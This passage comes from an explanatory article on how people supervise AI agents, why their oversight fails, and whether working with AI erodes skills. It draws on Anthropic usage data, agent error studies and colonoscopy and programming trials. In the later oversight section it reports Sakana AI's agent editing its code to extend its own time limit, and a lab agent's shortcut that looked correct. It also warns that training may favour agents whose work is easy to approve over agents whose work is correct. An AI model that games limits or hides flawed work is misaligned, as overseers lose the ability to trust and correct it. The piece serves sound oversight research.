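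The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer would at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and every session included a dangerous command, which is probably far more often than in normal use. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Independent researchers would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on the exact percentage.

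Judging by their settings, many users seem to find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Prompts about actions that are nearly always harmless are like frequent false alarms, and another Anthropic study found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

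If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user about each action. The user then starts reviewing without having followed the earlier steps, just after the check has repeatedly found something suspicious. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, the user can take time to catch up, because the agent waits.

### Interrupting an agent at work

People can also let an agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's usage study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

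Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step but keep watching and intervene when necessary. The data fit that account, but other explanations are possible. Users who have switched off the prompts can no longer refuse them, so some refusals probably turned into interruptions. Unhappy users may also have quit before they reached 750 sessions.

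An interruption does not always mean the user has caught a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason, and in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% share applied to both new and experienced users, these interruptions would have risen from 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced users. To judge whether that is good supervision, Anthropic would also need to know how many turns contained a mistake but were not interrupted.

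Most agent turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest are not. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Bainbridge thought people could not pay attention to a quiet display for that long, and few users are likely to try.

Watching an agent closely can narrow a person's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example into buying something extra. Supervised agents avoided more of the manipulation, but their supervisors focused on the path the agent had chosen, reported a heavier mental load and became less aware of the manipulation themselves.

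Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions work like takeover requests, and on the Volvo test track, drivers who got a request did better than drivers who had to notice trouble themselves. But an agent can ask only about problems it detects, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

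### Errors that look like finished work

Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, but agents' failures are often not obvious. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group.

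The agent produced a tidy file whose values fell within the accepted range, and the scientists first marked it as correct. When they examined the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have given a wrong answer with another set of flies.

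Another error in the same laboratory was even harder to see. Agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging, using files from both Python and MATLAB. Python numbers the first item in a list zero, while MATLAB numbers it one. An agent that ignores this difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame, even though the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

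The lead researcher had a quick check for larger mistakes. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the two lines on a graph of their movement should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something is wrong before any labelling begins. An expert can check this in a moment but would miss a shift of one frame, because the lines would still alternate.

Reading everything agents write is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer. An agent's own explanation of its steps is a poor substitute because it can be incomplete or wrong.

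Better displays help people find things in such records. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following agents, eight participants took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about what an agent had done, compared with 145 seconds using an existing display. But the participants had been told what to look for, and a supervisor usually has to notice problems unprompted. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants looking for agents' errors missed small mistakes with large effects. A new interface made them faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could make matters worse if it leads people to check less.

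*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) came to a similar conclusion with 36 participants who supervised agents writing code that contained silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. The number of defects they found varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence stayed the same. Supervisors who check more carefully only when they feel unsure would therefore not have done so on the tasks where people missed the most defects.

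Experienced developers use shortcuts that leave the same gap. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, 12 from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but a test can reveal only the kinds of failure it checks for. In one incident in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. No step in building or publishing caught the mistake. More than 170 applications went out with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

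The interviews cannot show how often such shortcuts fail, and the developers may have had good reason to use them, since checking everything would use up most of the time the agent saves. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers as choosing efficient over perfect oversight. They also found that developers did some of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do or revising its plan. Those controls do not depend on anyone noticing an error later.

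### More work than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. The table shows how the company's work changed.

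| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold. He and colleagues estimated that AI use was associated with a 1.46-fold increase, after comparing developers with their own earlier work and with coworkers in the same months. The company did not assign AI use at random, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

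Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. If the percentages in the table share the same starting point as those totals, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 0.11 to 0.99 (0.32 × 3.1) times the initial number of pull requests. The number of changes that received a written comment rose 1.7-fold (0.21 × 3.1 / 0.39), or about 1.1-fold per reviewer. Each reviewer was apparently giving real attention to about as many changes as before, while approving more of the others without comment or leaving them to the automated reviewer. He and colleagues likewise found that the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

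The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Much of the lost human review may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have replaced it well. But security holes, poor design and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble, and they do not always lead anyone to reverse a change. The study also covers only one company, which had generous AI budgets.

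A person who runs several agents at once meets the same limit. Let *W* be the time an agent works before it needs checking, and *R* the time a proper check takes. The number of agents that one person can check without leaving any of them waiting is at most

*n = 1 + W / R*

If an agent works for 45 minutes between checks and each check takes 15, one person can supervise four agents. If a faster model does the same work in 15 minutes and each check still takes 15, one person can supervise only two. To keep eight of the slower agents busy, a person has to cut each check to about six and a half minutes. The real limit is probably lower, because this calculation leaves no time for the person to remember what each agent was doing. An airline captain usually supervises one aircraft with the help of another pilot, but most agent software doesn't prevent one person from running more than eight agents.

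### Whether supervising makes people worse supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's paper directly to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising agents wears down the attention, critical judgement and expertise it requires.

Their argument is that people get worse at checking within one session and also lose skill over months or years. The Anthropic testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which is good evidence for the first claim, with the reservations above. An experiment lasting one afternoon cannot show whether people who work with AI lose the skills they need to check it.

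Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that has no close counterpart in an ordinary autopilot. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. If tired supervisors approve confident summaries without checking them, and a developer treats those approvals as signs of success, training could unintentionally favour agents whose work is easy to approve over agents whose work is correct. The researchers present this as a potential feedback loop and do not measure whether it has happened. A developer could check by comparing approvals with later, independent audits of the same work.

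They answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The usage data partly support both sides. Experienced users changed how they supervise, but users also adapted by learning to approve almost everything.

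Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and records are necessary but won't solve the problem by themselves, and the interface that raised confidence without raising accuracy supports them. They also argue that better-behaved models will still need supervision, because flexible systems will always fail sometimes. That argument is weaker on safety, because a more reliable agent may do less harm overall even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. But better models don't settle who will catch the remaining errors, which matters most where a single error could be severe.

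Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. They would also insert known errors into an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge objected that artificial failures destroy trust, but this objection is weaker for agents, because a distrustful supervisor can take time to check and the test can be harmless. In Anthropic's experiment, for instance, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that employers could use the results to punish people. Supervisors who expect planted errors may also reject more good work.

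### Fewer checks at better moments

Several of these researchers argue against supervising by constant approval. Anthropic says that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". *Looks Fine to Me* concludes that exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegating, and that people instead need help recognising when their evidence cannot support their conclusion. Passi and Singh want displays that highlight a few critical cues while the user can still act on them.

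Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. A plan covers a whole task in one document, and users can compare it with the request they wrote. In the study of manipulative websites, supervisors likewise almost always checked the agent's action when it asked them directly, for instance before placing an order. Neither result measures how many errors people caught. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and an agent's bad plans are probably more common than its dangerous commands.

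A rough calculation shows what a selective design would have to achieve. Let *h₁* be the share of dangerous actions that people catch when they approve everything, and *h₂* the share they catch when they see only a few requests. If the selective system stops for approval before a share *q* of the dangerous actions, people catch *q × h₂* of them. Selective review is better when

*q > h₁ / h₂*

With Anthropic's figures of 5% after many prompts and 17% early in a session, a rule that picked out more than 29% of the dangerous actions (*q* > 0.29) would work better in a long session than asking about everything. It would also save a lot of time, since an agent that asked only before the 0.8% of actions that look irreversible would ask eight times in 1,000 actions.

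By the same numbers, this would achieve little by itself. If people caught 17% of the dangerous actions they saw, they would still miss 83% even with a rule that picked out every one for review. Checks need to be more effective as well as less frequent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people write down their own view before they see the agent's, or review a finished unit of work instead of each command. They cite evidence that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, which gives software companies a reason not to build them.

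Whoever chooses the checkpoints also has to predict which actions will be dangerous. The company Sakana AI built an agent to do scientific research and found in tests that when experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A rule that paused the agent before payments, deletions and emails would not have caught this, because editing code was part of its ordinary work. A good plan doesn't guarantee good execution either. The laboratory's agent could have described the correct calculation for the flies and still taken its shortcut, and Mitchell and colleagues report that developers tend to treat a plan as an accurate account of what the agent will do.

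These weaknesses are a reason to prefer limits that work without anyone's attention, such as giving an agent no access to live customer data, and to keep human review for cases where a person has the knowledge and time to judge. Researchers could test that arrangement directly by randomly assigning supervisors to approve every action, to approve only plans and irreversible steps, or to review finished work, with the same hidden errors in each group. They could then compare the errors each group caught, the good work it rejected and the hours it spent.

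## Skill loss among people who work with AI

Reserving human review for cases that a person knows enough to judge works only if people who use AI still have that knowledge. The three separate worries are that experts lose a skill they had, that beginners never gain it, and that people do worse immediately after the tool is taken away.

Suppose a programmer finds 80% of the faults in a program with an AI tool and 60% without it. When the tool breaks down, their results fall by 20 points, but they may always have found 60% on their own. They have lost skill only if they used to find more, say 70%, and would still find only 60% after some weeks of unaided work. A beginner who rises from 40% to 60% with the tool has improved, but has also missed some learning if an equally able beginner who practised without it reached 70%. An expert who has lost skill needs refresher practice, and the beginner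 needs different training, while someone who has lost no skill but does better with the tool may need only a backup tool.

### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems now mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

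*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the system arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

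The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not eliminate the fall. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, 39 more than they did. The number of advanced adenomas they found per examination did not change.

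Budzyń and colleagues warned that other changes that winter might have affected their results. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the heavier workload might have tired the doctors. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and at least some of the extra ones took up time previously spent on screening, so total workload may have risen much less. A change in the mix of patients is harder to rule out. The researchers did not know why doctors had referred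 37% of the patients, and people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

On days with AI, detection was 25.3%, also lower than before, although that difference was not statistically significant. Both rates would fall if the patients had changed, but also if doctors had become less attentive in general. Detection fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why detection fell more at some centres than others, but it explains a fall across all four less well.

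Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They also cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The Polish study is therefore moderate evidence that doctors who use AI on some days do worse on days without it, but only weak evidence that they have lost the ability to do better.

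### Norwegian endoscopists after the AI had gone

If only the doctors' habits changed, their detection should recover once they stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger.

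| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did measurably worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a small loss is still possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after doctors stop using AI. An average over the whole period could hide a dip in the first weeks.

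The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to the AI, they had little chance to become dependent on it, and the trial would be weaker evidence about doctors who do rely on AI.

The inexperienced doctors' 36.3% detection rate mostly reflects who did the examinations rather than lasting learning. Three of the doctors with lower detection rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. If all seven doctors had kept their original rates, the group would have scored about 35.8%.

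Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady and the doctors who were best at detection improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal, though doctors might have improved over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

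### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked whether AI stops people from learning skills in the first place. They did the work with Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want a result unfavorable to AI. Their 52 participants had all programmed in Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

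Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* (2026). The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

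The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to catch mistakes in AI-written code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out how to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. Bainbridge thought operators need this kind of practice.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

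| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
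| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average of the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. These scores don't show that anyone can use AI safely by asking for explanations, because participants chose how to work, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener or better programmers. The fair comparison would be with the keener half of the group without AI, who may have scored well above 67%. The groups are also very small, and Shen and Tamkin divided them into low and high scorers after seeing the results, which exaggerates the contrast.

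The experiment lasted about an hour, and no participant's job depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm users' skills more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less from the user, but they did not test agents.

### Longer follow-ups and other skills

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other trials that tested people without AI after they had used it. In each trial below, the researchers randomly assigned the kind of help each person got.

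| Task and participants | Kind of AI help | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, about 1,000 school students | A chatbot with no restrictions | Exam scores 17% lower |
| The same trial | A chatbot that gave hints, not solutions | No detectable loss |
| Several trials, 1,222 people | Assistance on request | 0.42 standard deviations worse, mainly among those who asked for solutions |
| Study, 120 people | A chatbot with no restrictions | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
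| Essay writing, 117 people | ChatGPT | Better essays, but no detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| Proctored test, 211 people | An assistant | 0.27 standard deviations better, with most of the gain left after a week |

The results range from clear harm to clear benefit. The maths trial gives the best evidence that the tool's design matters, because students did not choose which chatbot they got. In the trial that found a benefit, the people who gained were mainly those who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it, but people in this trial chose how to use the assistant.

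Later work on people who choose for themselves whether to use AI has the same weakness. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more reliant on AI improved more slowly, except those on teams for two elite competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI in addition to practising, or the teams may select people who learned despite relying on AI.

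Researchers will find it increasingly hard to recruit comparison groups that work without AI. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that more developers are declining to join its productivity study because they do not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). This means the people who depend most on AI are the least likely to take part. Employers who want staff to practise without AI may meet the same resistance.

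### Whether the next generation will have the skills

Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned earlier, when they ran plants by hand. The same could happen in software if senior programmers who learned to debug by hand now check AI-written code, and the juniors who will replace them never learn to debug. The trials support the first step of this argument, that people who hand over work often learn less from it. They do not show that the next generation of supervisors will be less competent, because the longest follow-up in the table is 45 days and people have many other chances to learn over a career.

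A worker's age may also matter less than Bainbridge's account suggests. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had at least seven years' experience, and people at every level of experience scored lower with AI. A veteran who has AI do all the work with a new tool may understand the tool no better than a newcomer does.

Unlike the controllers in a 1983 chemical plant, an AI assistant can also explain the work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who trained with AI performed better in their later examinations than those who trained without it. The study covers only six doctors, but it is a counterexample to the idea that learning with AI must leave people less capable.

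There could also be fewer successors if companies use AI for the simple tasks that juniors used to learn on. Better teaching tools would not help people who are never hired, and Fan cites early evidence that companies adopting AI have hired fewer juniors.

### When a lost skill no longer matters

People have given up many skills without regret. Shen and Tamkin point out that accounting software freed professionals from calculation so they could look for better tax strategies. They expect remembering the exact syntax of code to matter less as AI improves. A hospital could likewise argue that how well its doctors detect abnormalities without AI matters little if they nearly always have it.

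A short calculation shows when that argument works. Suppose AI adds *b* percentage points to a clinic's original detection rate, but doctors who are used to it detect *d* points fewer than they originally did when it is off. If the AI is off for a share *w* of examinations, the clinic still does better than before it had AI as long as

*w < b / (b + d)*

Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic had that gain with AI and the Polish loss of 6.0 points without it, it would detect more overall unless the AI were off in more than 57% of examinations. Rare breakdowns and cyberattacks would then be a poor reason to avoid AI. But the gain may be smaller, because Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in such trials were already doing worse than usual without AI. In Poland, detection with AI was below the original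 rate, so the calculation does not support using AI there.

The calculation also covers only a person who fills in when the tool is missing, not one who has to notice when the tool is wrong. Someone checking the tool needs the skill every time the AI makes a mistake, even if it is almost always available, and overseers of agents already miss many errors. Fan adds that schools adapted to earlier technologies by teaching the harder work that machines could not do, but that students can now hand much of that work to AI.

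A person who is still the fallback therefore still needs the skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, proposes asking whether the person in the loop could still do the job without the AI. That test is too strict for some jobs, since a person can check a result without being able to produce it. The scientist who looked at whether a fly's legs moved in opposite phase did this, but had to know how flies walk. A software company can let its programmers forget a library's syntax, which they can look up, but programmers who have to approve code still need to be able to find faults in it.
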